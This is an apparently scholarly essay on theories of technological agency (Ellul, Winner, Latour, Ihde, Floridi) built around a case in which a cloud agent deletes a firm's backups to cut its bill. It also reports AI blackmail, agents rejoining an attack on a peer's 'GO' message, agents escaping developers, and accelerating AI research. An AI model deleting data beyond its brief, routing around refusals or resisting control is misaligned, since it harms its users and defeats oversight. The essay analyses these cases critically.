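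In *AI as social technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) developed this point and connected it to power. They use the term "coarse-graining" for any simplified representation meant to keep the important features of something complicated. Their best example comes from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. This made a national market possible, but it also let grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked purely technical.

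The grades moved money from farmers to elevator owners without having any aims. A social technology can have large effects in this way because it changes what is profitable for the people who use it, and those people, like the elevator owners, do have aims. The same incentives can even spread the technology. If graded grain is cheaper to trade, merchants who use grades will undercut those who don't, and more of the trade will come under the grades without anyone intending that result. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quoted an older essay in which Shalizi gave markets and bureaucracies a "drive" to expand but rejected words such as "agenda" and "purpose" as too anthropomorphic.

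Language models, on this account, are coarse-grainings of their training text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters are in the training data. The model loses detail because training rewards good average performance, which accepts worse results in rare situations in return for better results in common ones. The model may give no sign that it has met a rare situation. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) had already made a similar comparison in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, arguing that machine learning in general sorts people into categories as a bureaucracy does and allocates things as a market does.

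Farrell and colleagues also explained why people mistake such systems for agents. Large social systems are hard to think about, and people have long passed on information through stories about characters. For example, people talk about what the market wants, and the law treats companies as persons for some purposes. The mistake is especially easy to make with a chatbot because it answers in the first person.

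This explanation is plausible for chatbots, but it doesn't prove that people are always wrong to see an agent, since they are also inclined to see agents where there are some. It also doesn't cover the cloud agent, whose log looks purposeful without any conversation.

### What the view makes of a system that acts

Markets can get round obstacles without an overall plan. If a city caps rents, some landlords turn their flats into holiday lets and others start charging separately for furniture. Each landlord is dealing with only a few flats, though the combined effect may look like a coordinated evasion of the cap. By contrast, when the cloud agent works round a refusal, the same system that meets the obstacle also holds the overall target.

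Bureaucracies come closer to this. A tax office that loses a court case can draft a new rule with the same purpose and order every branch to apply it. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and a founder of AI, described organisations as vast distributed computers. In January 1956 he and Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived, so they ran the program with people. They gave instruction cards to Simon's wife, his three children (aged nine to thirteen) and some graduate students, and each person acted as one component. According to Simon's memoirs, which Shalizi (2025) quotes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the group proved the theorems, so a group can apparently carry out a search that none of its members is carrying out.

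Real bureaucracies are less unified than that. *AI as social technology* borrows an example from Simon and two co-authors, who studied a US agency that created public jobs in the Depression and had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Officials at every level of an organisation have to settle conflicts like this, and they revise its goals as they do so. Much of their coordination comes from adjusting to one another, not from orders. A bureaucracy therefore seldom pursues one goal through one connected series of steps, whereas the cloud agent, which had a single target and a few hours to reach it, did roughly that.

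The cloud case also differs from a bureaucracy in who does the planning. When a tax office finds a way round a court ruling, people in the office do the planning, even if none of them understands all of it. An environment theorist can therefore say that the only actors are human and that the bureaucracy organises what they do. In the cloud case, no person worked out that deleting the backups would help to reach the target. If the planning has to belong to somebody, we can't work out who from the comparison with bureaucracies.

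Farrell, Shalizi and their colleagues have changed their answer as AI has changed. In 2025 they accepted that future AI systems might be more like agents, but said that language models were no more agents than library card catalogues were. Shalizi wrote more bluntly that the models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. In his view, a model told to "be an agent" only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

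Farrell made the same point in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, using the epic singers of 1930s Yugoslavia. These singers couldn't read and didn't memorise their epics, which could run to thousands of lines. They learned a stock of formulas and situations and used it to compose a new version at each performance. In Farrell's comparison, a language model corresponds to the tradition, not the singer. It produces text only when someone prompts it, whereas a singer watches the audience and cuts the tale short if people grow restless.

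By October 2026 AI agents had solved major open problems in mathematics and broken into other people's computer systems. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) wrote that an agent is a store of written culture that can now act out its own stories, rather than a parrot or a god. The model continues a story about what, say, a helpful assistant would do next, and the results of its commands become part of the story. In a companion piece, *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) added that this view doesn't treat AI as an individual intelligence in the making.

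Some evidence supports the storybook account. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, its developer Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on its own survival. Shalizi and Farrell also cite an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had apparently paused after realising what it was taking part in, but it rejoined the attack when another agent messaged it "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This would be strange behaviour for something with a settled aim of its own, whether to attack or to refrain, but it is easier to understand if the message moved the agent into a different story.

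But the account seems to imply that some AI systems have goals, which goes further than Shalizi's earlier position allowed. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it measures the temperature and acts to bring it to a set level. A model that only produces text doesn't do this, so Shalizi's denial was reasonable for the model alone. The cloud agent has a goal in at least this sense, because it keeps checking the bill and acting to bring it down to the target. It is also closer to Farrell's singer than the model alone is, since it changes its performance in response to how the world receives it, though it still lacks the singer's human relationship with an audience.

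Saying that agents' moves come from human culture also doesn't settle whether agents act. An accountant's methods come from textbooks and former colleagues, and the accountant still acts. Playing a role can be acting too, since someone who plays a burglar in a real house and leaves with the silver has still taken it. The storybook account works better as an explanation of agents' behavior, including why they sometimes change course so abruptly, than as an argument that they don't act.

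### Why the firm handed over the account

On the environment view, the main cause of the deletion was the incentives that led the firm to give an agent full access to its cloud account. The saving was $10,500 a month and appeared on the next bill. The backups would have been useful only if the database had failed, which doesn't happen in most months. The agent went through the storage in an afternoon, which might have taken an engineer a week. A login without permission to delete would have kept the agent from meeting its target, just as a sensitive brake would have made Uber's car look worse than its rivals. If other booking firms were already cutting costs with agents, this one would have had trouble matching their prices without doing the same.

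The bill was part of the problem because, like the Chicago grain grades, it left out information. It recorded what each item cost, and the list of stored files showed when a program had last read each one. By those measures, backups look the same as files nobody needs. The firm had asked for a lower bill, and any person or program managing the account by those figures would have been inclined to delete the backups.

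Incentives explain data loss across the industry better than they explain the loss at this firm. A more careful manager would have saved these backups, so the loss fails Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test when the firm is considered alone. Across thousands of firms with the same incentives, one careful manager makes almost no difference, and some firms will keep losing data. The incentives are also a better explanation of why the firm took the risk than of what the agent did with its access. Even with the same competitors and the same login, the firm would have kept its backups if the agent had stopped to ask about the unread files.

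The obvious remedy is for cloud providers to delay agents' deletions by 30 days by default. The providers would probably have to adopt this rule together, or a regulator would have to impose it on all of them. A provider that adopted it alone would have to charge customers for another month of storage they had asked to drop, or pay for it itself, and some customers would move to a provider without the delay.

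## The view that technology as a whole is already out of control

A rule that makes every cloud provider delay deletions can help only if somebody can still impose such rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that legislatures, courts and treaties can do so. Jacques Ellul, who set out the idea of autonomous technique in *The Technological Society* (1954), was much less hopeful, because he thought people mostly carry out technical development without directing it.

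### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul's subject was "technique", by which he meant any consistent method of getting a result. Striking a flint to make a spark is a technique, and so is using a lathe or a filing system. According to Heystee's *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023), Ellul thought that earlier societies had kept their techniques within limits. People used the methods they had inherited, made little effort to improve them, and rarely learned what their neighbours were doing. This changed around the end of the eighteenth century, when several conditions, including a growing population and a favourable economy, happened to coincide. Modern technique is the whole body of methods that people have developed for maximum efficiency in every field of activity.

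Ellul attributed six features to modern technique, including automatism and self-augmentation. Automatism means that calculation determines which method people use. Once engineers have found that one method yields more than another, adopting the more productive one is no more a personal decision than judging that four is greater than three. Self-augmentation means that technique grows by creating problems that only more technique can solve. Heystee's example is software that recognises images and language, which people needed because earlier technology had produced more data than they could process.

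Monism is the claim that techniques form a single whole, so a society can't keep the good ones and refuse the bad. Ellul thought, for instance, that no society could have reached nuclear power without first developing the atomic bomb. The linking of techniques means that one method makes others necessary. When machines began to produce more goods, people had to move to cities to make and consume them, and the cities then needed planning and mass amusement to be bearable. Universalism means that technique spreads to every country and every part of life. In Ellul's day, ports, railways and ships already followed much the same standards everywhere, and artists depended on modern finance and telecommunications to reach an audience.

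Autonomy, the last feature, sums up the others. Ellul claimed that technical needs drive economics and politics far more than the reverse. On his account, the growth of cities had more to do with distributing factory goods efficiently than with the factory owners' desire for wealth. He also thought that technique had escaped moral judgment, and that the people who run a method disregard objections to its cruelty unless the cruelty also makes it less efficient.

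Some of this is overstated. Physics did not require the bomb to come first, since the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb exploded. That reactor was part of the bomb programme, which suggests that the war set the order. The claim about economics is also too strong. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Winner (1977) generally defended Ellul but cited Jacob Schmookler's finding that, over many decades, markets had substantially influenced which inventions people made.

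Ellul often wrote as if technique were a being that wants things and makes decisions. Heystee reads this as a manner of speaking, since technique exists only in what people and machines do. Winner likewise denied that the theory has technology steering itself. People still steer it, but their relationship to it is not the one that the ordinary idea of a tool suggests. Ellul also allowed that if enough individuals took a stand, they might change society's direction. His claim is best understood as describing a very strong tendency. This makes it more believable but harder to refute, because he could treat any successful resistance as an exception.

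### Ends that change to fit the means

Winner explained how such a tendency could work without a mysterious force behind it. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to match the means they have. People usually imagine that they choose an end, pick a tool for it, and judge the result by the original end. Winner thought this was rare in large technical systems, because most people deal with them at only one point, usually as consumers.

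His best example is the American college entrance test. A computer marked the papers, so the test covered only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil. Students spent much of their last school year practising for it. An official at the testing organisation reported hearing from teachers that schools would stop valuing writing if the test didn't require it. Nobody had decided that writing was unimportant. Schools had wanted educated pupils, but because the test offered a cheap way to measure education, they gradually came to want what it could measure.

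Winner also discussed large organisations that deliberately change which ends are pursued, such as the railways and oil companies that came to control the agencies meant to regulate them. These examples fit Ellul's view less well, because the railways' owners knew what they wanted and got it, which looks like ordinary political power.

The other part of Winner's account is what he called the loss of agency, in which the people in charge of a large system may know too little about it to steer it. On 1 August 1914, after ordering the German army to mobilise, Kaiser Wilhelm heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the arrangements had taken a year to complete. The historian Barbara Tuchman, whose account Winner used, pointed to evidence that the army could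 have stopped, which would mean that the Kaiser had the power to halt the plan but didn't know it.

Winner describes a failure of measurement in the Vietnam War. In 1966 analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that American bombing of North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on its ability to fight in the South. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges and railway lines destroyed but hadn't systematically asked whether the damage weakened the enemy's ability or will to go on. The analysts then recommended a barrier of new weapons and sensors. They expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it eventually, so it would need repeated improvement. This is a very good example of what Ellul called self-augmentation. Still, the analysts worked for the military and did discover that the bombing was failing, so the military had some ability to assess its own results.

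### Heystee on rogue AI

Heystee used Ellul to criticise people who fear that an AI system will go rogue, particularly the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be catastrophic if its goals conflicted with theirs, even if only careless programming caused the conflict. The Center has warned of similar dangers, including systems that seek power to pursue their goals unhindered.

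Heystee calls a system rogue if it openly opposes people and frustrates what they want. A system is out of control if it runs counter to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. Technique is out of control in this sense but not rogue, because it meets little opposition. Schools train accountants and doctors to work efficiently, people learn to want what efficient methods can supply, and anyone who prefers an inefficient life ends up at the margins of society, where they can't interfere.

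On this basis, Heystee attributed three mistakes to Bostrom and the Center. They assume the danger will come from an identifiable machine. They assume people can still redirect AI development to get the benefits without the harms. And they assume technology will get out of control in the future, if at all, when it already has.

The argument needs a standard for what human purposes are. If people have come to want what technique provides, and get it, it is unclear whose purposes the technological society frustrates. Heystee could answer that people would want other things if they had grown up elsewhere, which is probably true of speed and convenience. But parents in 1700 wanted their children to survive infancy, and modern medicine and sanitation serve that wish much better than older methods.

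The complaint about a particular machine also shows less than Heystee thought. No switch would turn off a whole society's pursuit of efficiency, but engineers can read an AI agent's log, rerun the agent on a copy of the data, restrict its login, or shut it down. These measures may fail against a very capable system, and Bostrom discussed how hard it might be to confine one. Still, the difference suggests that Bostrom was describing a separate danger from Ellul's rather than misdescribing his.

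Ellul's problem could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked, because hospitals and schools might still adopt whatever scored best on the available measures, until hardly anyone remembered wanting anything else. Bostrom's problem could arise in a society that had kept technique in its place, as Ellul thought older societies did, if one laboratory built a system that copied itself to other computers and resisted every attempt to stop it. A real society can have both problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

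Heystee had a stronger case about redirecting AI. The 2023 article predicted that the social forces behind AI would not respond to calls for a pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found soon afterwards that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports the prediction less than it seems to, because most of the period METR measured came before Amodei's appeal. Heystee also acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety itself expects the pursuit of efficiency to shape AI development, even at the expense of safety.

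The third charge dates from 2023, when Heystee could write that no machine had yet resisted people in any significant way. By September 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views on control, AI agents had escaped their developers in several incidents, so Bostrom's danger, too, is no longer only in the future. Heystee conceded at the end of the article that rogue AI might be a real threat, and asked only that warnings about it not hide what was already happening. That request is reasonable whether or not Bostrom made any of the three mistakes.

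### The autonomy of technical development and the autonomy of a device

Ellul claims that technical development as a whole is autonomous. An AI agent is autonomous only in the sense that it works without step-by-step instructions. People who argue about whether AI is "autonomous" often switch between these two senses without noticing.

A device's autonomy usually comes from somebody who can withdraw it, as the manager in the cloud case could have done at any time by cancelling the agent's login. If Ellul was right that technical development is autonomous, nobody granted it that autonomy, so nobody can withdraw it.

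The two kinds of autonomy also require different evidence. A researcher can find out how autonomous an agent is by counting how much it does between instructions, but to find out whether technical development is autonomous, historians have to look at what happened when people tried to give up a technique that worked. Governments phased out useful chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, which seems to count against Ellul. A follower of Ellul might reply that manufacturers had substitutes, so one technique merely replaced another. A better test would be a case where a society gave up a useful technique without a substitute and remained less efficient as a result.

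Autonomous devices may not fit Ellul's picture well. Winner quotes Ellul as saying that a person who always picks the most efficient method isn't choosing at all: "A machine could effect the same operation." Ellul had in mind a machine that simply outputs the best answer. The cloud agent might have spared the backups on another run, so its behaviour was less automatic than that of the person Ellul describes.

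### AI that does AI research

The two kinds of autonomy are harder to separate when an agent helps build the next generation of AI, because what the device does by itself is then also a step in technical development. Feenberg told the students in Japan that calling technology autonomous does not mean "that it makes itself", since people still do the inventing. That could stop being true if agents do the inventing in AI research.

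The best evidence about how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. The team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

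Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to work without clear answers.

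Outsiders can't check the main conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it didn't want to help other developers speed up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The calculation starts from the fact that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally:

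progress in algorithms ∝ √labour × √computing power for experiments

With computing power fixed, doubling this progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that AI now multiplies researchers' effective labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about twelve.

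The result depends heavily on holding computing power for experiments fixed. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from that used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers had become faster would also want to run many more experiments. Using a similar formula, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, Tadepalli concluded that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. For example, if both inputs grow tenfold, labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

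Either estimate is probably compatible with Ellul's view. If AI makes researchers faster, they run short of machines for their experiments, and the company supplies more. This is self-augmentation, whichever input contributes more. But Tadepalli took the result to favour laws that restrict computing power for research. Governments could enforce such laws by inspecting the buildings that house the computers. If such a law worked, people would be deciding the next step, which would count against Ellul's view.

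People still do the inventing, with a great deal of help from AI. METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The assessment offers much less evidence about whether those people are free to decide what comes next. METR had planned to check one such decision, how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

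People can find the acceleration alarming without agreeing with Ellul. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement by AI less than a year away, and thought it would probably go very badly. But Mowshowitz also wrote that the public could stop the companies, or that the companies could choose to stop.

Faster research does make that choice harder, because decisions take time. If research doubles in speed, a legislature that takes eighteen months to pass a rule will face three years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time it finishes. Like the Kaiser, the people who could stop the process also may not learn in time that they need to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic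 risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also judged that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

AI research therefore connects the two kinds of autonomy, but only as a matter of degree. As agents do more of the work unsupervised, development speeds up and people have less time to redirect it. This could happen even if every agent followed its instructions.

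### The backups as an unmeasured precaution

On Ellul's view, it makes little difference whether the manager or the agent deleted the backups, because both were carrying out a calculation whose result was already fixed. The backups cost about $5,500 a month, and the agent had no figure for their value to compare with that cost. Winner would add that the firm's aim had changed before the agent started work. The firm presumably wanted to run a dependable booking service at a reasonable cost, but the cloud provider's bill offered one exact number, and lowering it became the goal.

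Ellul would also have predicted what the firm did next. Hardly any firm would give up agents after the loss. A firm would instead buy a program to monitor them, which would cost money and bring problems of its own. That program would be more technique, as is the 30-day delay on deletions.

But efficiency explains the deletion less well than it seems to. Suppose that losing the customer database would cost the firm $2 million, and that the chance of needing the backups in any month is one in 200. The backups are then worth $10,000 a month, nearly twice what they cost, and an efficient firm would keep them. The calculation went wrong because it left out this value. Ellul could reply that technical societies habitually leave out what they can't easily measure, and the bombing of North Vietnam supports this. But many firms do estimate the value of their backups.

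Backups are a technique too. Somebody in the firm had set them up because engineers had learned from failed disks that copying data is cheaper than losing it. The pursuit of efficiency, which Ellul would blame for the deletion, also produced the backups, so it can't by itself explain why they disappeared that afternoon.

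## Older theories in which artefacts already act

The tool view, the environment view and Ellul's theory each leave out part of what happened on the afternoon when the backups disappeared. In two other theories, both decades older than current AI, ordinary artefacts already take part in action. The French philosopher Bruno Latour, in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), dismissed both the neutral tool and the technology that nobody can master as myths, and thought each mirrored the other. The American philosopher Don Ihde described devices that people deal with almost as if they were someone. If either theory covers the cloud agent, philosophers may not need a new category for AI agents, and the term "artificial actor" may only rename an existing idea.

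### Ihde's four relations

Ihde distrusted general claims about technology as a whole and preferred to ask how people experience particular devices. He called his method postphenomenology, after phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, describes the four relations he found between people, technologies and the world.

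In an embodiment relation, people perceive or act through a device, as when they talk to a friend by phone. In a hermeneutic relation, people read a device to learn about the world, as a doctor reads a brain scan. In an alterity relation, they deal with the device itself, as when they get money from a cash machine. In a background relation, the device affects their surroundings without them paying attention to it, as an air conditioner does.

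| Relation | Ihde's scheme | In the booking firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | The manager stops a server through the agent |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | The manager reads the agent's report to learn what is in the account |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | The manager types an instruction and the agent answers |
| Background | human (technology / world) | The agent works while the manager is in a meeting |

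The arrow points at whatever the person is attending to. An AI agent can stand in all four relations in one day, which fits Ihde's view that technologies have no essence apart from their use. He pointed out that the typewriter and the telephone began as equipment for people who were blind or hard of hearing.

Ihde's alterity relation comes closest to treating a device as an actor. He called the device in such a relation a quasi-other, and his examples included a spinning top, a toy robot and a sports car. A quasi-other only has to seem to its user to have a life of its own, whatever is happening inside it.

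This makes the cloud case awkward. The agent was a quasi-other while the manager was typing the instruction, before the agent had done anything. When it deleted the backups, the manager was in a meeting and nobody was interacting with it, so Ihde's scheme puts it in the background, the same category as air conditioning.

### Verbeek's second arrow

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek added a relation that fits better. Phenomenologists use the word "intentionality" for the way experience is directed at something, as seeing is always seeing something. It doesn't imply having a plan. In what Verbeek called composite intentionality, a device directs itself at the world and a person directs themselves at its results. One of his examples is photography by starlight, where a very long exposure shows a landscape as no human eye could see it. The scheme is

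human → (technology → world)

and it differs from the hermeneutic relation only in the second arrow. The cloud agent was directed at the bill and the stored files, and the manager was directed at the agent's report. The second arrow is still there when the manager leaves the room.

Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, objects that in all these schemes no arrow runs from the technology to the person. They therefore cannot show an agent that interrupts the manager to ask about the unread files. Ritter thinks postphenomenologists have taken the autonomy of technology too lightly and describe how people relate to devices but not how devices relate to people, though Ritter doesn't go as far as saying that technologies use people. Some postphenomenologists have started to fill the gap. Ritter cites Dmytro Mykhailov and Nicola Liberati, who argue that a technology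 can be directed at other objects without anyone being aware of it, and the deletion is an example.

### Chatbots and companion robots

Chatbots have challenged Ihde's categories more than cloud agents have, because people talk to them. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, wrote that the classical notion of alterity is "under pressure", and asked whether AI systems are quasi-others in a more radical sense than earlier machines.

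Some postphenomenologists think the term now covers too much, since it puts a spinning top and a chatbot in the same class. Their main examples are Replika, a companion chatbot, and RealDoll, a sex doll that can come with a talking robotic head. One owner considers himself married to his doll. When an update to Replika disabled erotic role-play in February 2023, some users grieved as if a partner had left them, and the company eventually let people with older accounts return to the previous version. These critics propose a further category, the "another-other", which Kanemitsu had introduced for social robots that come closer to human otherness. Supporters of extending it to such cases argue that conversation matters more than a body, so a chatbot can qualify while a robot seal that can't talk probably won't.

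The evidence for this comes largely from press interviews with people who are deeply attached to these products, so it shows that such experiences occur but not how common they are. Supporters of the new category themselves say that chatbots and robots are usually still tools and toys. The evidence is also about users, who can fall in love with a program that only replies.

*Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, 2025) compares ChatGPT's interface with earlier apps built on the same family of models. In those apps, the user typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it. ChatGPT looked like a messaging app. It ran on the phones and laptops people already owned, and they brought to it the habits they had formed by messaging one another. The paper concludes that the interface itself inclines people towards an alterity relation. This seems right, and it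 makes alterity a poor guide to what a system can do, because adding or removing a chat window on the cloud agent would not change the loop that deleted the backups.

In *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024) made the bolder claim that ChatGPT itself interprets, whereas older instruments only display. The mercury in a thermometer expands, and the person looking at it works out what that means. ChatGPT does some of the interpreting before the user sees anything, by relating the question to its training data and shaping an answer to suit.

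They supported this with a few prompts from January 2024, including a request to Microsoft's image generator for a surrealist picture of the inner workings of language models. They rightly called the argument speculative. When they asked ChatGPT whether it could interpret the world, it said no, and they reasonably discounted the answer because people had trained it to describe itself that way. But its fluent answers also come from training, so it is hard to see why those should count as evidence of interpretation if the denial doesn't count against it. Their standard for making meaning is also low, since they accept any text coherent enough for everyday use. The contrast with the thermometer still holds, because a thermometer responds to one quantity in one way, while ChatGPT's response to a sentence depends on the rest of the conversation.

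Other critics think the problem lies in Ihde's own writing and predates chatbots. He presented the four relations as distinct but also said that they form a continuum, which leaves it unclear where alterity starts. He also seems to have made the user mostly responsible for turning a device into an other, although postphenomenologists officially hold that people and technologies shape each other. If this reading is correct, adding an another-other to the list won't help much, because the user's experience would still determine what belongs in that category. In *Ecological Hermeneutic Phenomenology*, Blok instead argues that AI shows the limits of studying single artefacts, since this neglects the political and economic setting, and an environment theorist would agree.

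### The citizen and the gun

Latour's theory doesn't depend on anyone's experience. His best-known example starts from the slogan Feenberg used to illustrate the tool view, that people kill people and guns don't. Supporters of gun control reply that guns kill people. Latour thought both sides made the same mistake of deciding in advance what the person and the gun are.

Latour imagined an angry person who wants revenge but is too weak to take it, and who picks up a gun. If the person then does exactly what they had meant to do, the gun was a tool. If the gun's function takes over, the technology was in control. Latour thought a third outcome was more common, in which the two together acquire a goal that neither had before, as when someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. The actor is then a "citizen-gun" rather than the citizen or the gun alone. The gun has changed too, since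 a gun pointed at someone who is screaming is a different object from a gun in a drawer.

Latour called each participant in an action an "actant", because "agent" sounds odd for a thing. In his account, a person or thing acts if it makes a difference to a course of action, and the action belongs to the whole association of people and things. He attributed flying, for example, to the US Air Force rather than to its B-52s.

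This describes the cloud case fairly well. The manager wanted a lower bill and a business that could survive a database failure. The agent had no goal concerning the bill before someone gave it an instruction. Together they pursued a lower bill by any route the login allowed, which had been nobody's goal that morning. Latour would also count the login and the bill as actants, and would probably say that the firm deleted the backups, in the same sense that the air force flies.

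### An agent and a speed bump

Latour's other well-known actant is a speed bump on a university campus. It makes drivers slow down to protect their suspension, which in Latour's experience works on more people than a sign telling them to slow down for the students' sake. The bump does this job day and night for the engineers who installed it, long after they have left. Latour called this delegation, and the term applies equally well to the cloud agent.

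The bump, though, stays where it is until somebody moves it, even if drivers find they can avoid it by crossing the grass, whereas the agent tries another command if the cloud provider refuses the first. A theory that is supposed to make a new category unnecessary should be able to account for this difference.

Latour uses the term "program of action" for both the intentions of people and the functions of artefacts, and FutureLearn notes that he drew no distinction between them at this level. AI agents therefore qualify as actants in the same way as a doorstop. This standard is much looser than that of Floridi and Sanders, who also require learning.

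Latour's general account of tools does offer a basis for a distinction. In it, somebody pursuing a goal meets an obstacle, searches for a way round, and finds something that helps. A chimpanzee that wants a banana picks up a stick, finds it too blunt and stops to sharpen it. The chimpanzee makes the detour and finds the stick along the way, whereas in the cloud case the software makes the detour. Latour's followers could therefore separate agents from speed bumps by asking which member of an association does the searching. They would have to give up some of the symmetry in his claim that it doesn't matter whether the person enlists the gun or the gun enlists the person, but that seems a small concession.

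Ihde's relations describe what using a device is like, which can change completely while the device does the same things. They appear to do better at telling the agent from the speed bump, since people converse only with the agent. But suppose the university fits the bump with a loudspeaker that greets drivers and thanks them for slowing down, while the booking firm removes the agent's chat window and starts it from a timer. The bump is then a quasi-other and the agent is part of the background, although still only the agent can find its way round a refusal.

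Verbeek's second arrow, which stands for a technology's directedness at the world, separates an AI agent from a speed bump but not from a speed camera. The bump isn't directed at anything, but the camera registers passing cars and the police look at its pictures. Like the bump, though, the camera cannot replan.

### Shared agency

Defenders of these theories can answer that the test is unfair. Ihde wanted to describe experience, and Latour wanted to stop dividing the world into subjects that act and objects that don't. Latour said he wasn't trying to turn machines into social actors. According to the introduction to his *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, machines don't think as people do or decide how they will act, but their behaviour often plays a comparable role. On this reading, calling something an actant starts an investigation. The next step is to trace everything the deletion depended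 on, including the login and the missing approval step, which people arguing about the agent's mind might never consider.

This reply explains the accident well, but it is less helpful to a firm that wants to prevent the next one, because the firm needs to know which members of the association will adapt. If the firm removes the delete command, most of its software will stop with an error, but an agent with a savings target may shorten the files' retention period so that they expire automatically.

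Other defenders have tried to describe what people and AI systems do together. Varshney and a co-author start from Elizabeth Anscombe's view that acting intentionally involves "practical knowledge", roughly knowing what one is doing and being able to say why. The manager didn't know the backups were being deleted, and so wasn't deleting them intentionally by Anscombe's standard. They also consider shared intention, the kind that two people have when they carry a piano downstairs, and propose a "relational" kind that depends on the relationship between the parties. Shared intention suits the job of cutting the bill better than it suits the deletion, because people carrying a piano keep track of each other, while the manager was in a meeting and wasn't following what the AI system did.

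The most practical version is relational co-agency. *Behind the Paper*, an essay introducing an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that action is distributed across people, AI systems and institutions, and that AI agents are neither mere tools nor fully autonomous actors. It proposes examining such arrangements along four dimensions: initiative, decision scope, oversight, and who answers for the outcome. In the booking firm, the manager initiated the job and the agent initiated the deletion. The agent's decision scope was whatever the login permitted. There was no oversight until the next bill arrived, and nobody had settled in advance who would answer for a loss. Settling these four points before handing over the login would probably have saved the backups.

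A speed bump has no initiative and makes no decisions, so this framework passes the test that Latour's fails. But it passes because "initiative" is already on the list. The essay calls the AI's initiative "apparent" and says that human decisions and institutional goals enable and limit it. *From Fear to Framework*, a follow-up, adds that the challenge "is not machine agency in isolation". Both points are fair, but they are equally true of an employee, whose initiative also depends on what the firm allows. They don't settle whether the agent showed initiative when it turned to the backups or only appeared to.

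## The view that AI agents are a new kind of actor

Whether the cloud agent showed initiative or only appeared to depends on what initiative requires. Philosophers who credit machines with agency have mostly done so by lowering the requirements for agency, rather than by attributing greater abilities to machines. The best-known such account is in Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), and Figà-Talamanca later criticised it using the example of the octopus's tentacle. Floridi and Sanders, who worked in computer ethics, wanted to be able to say that a program had done good or harm without first settling whether it had a mind.

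### Three criteria and a level of abstraction

On their account, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, which is less than engineers usually mean by the word. It is adaptable if experience can change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next, so that an observer would say it learns.

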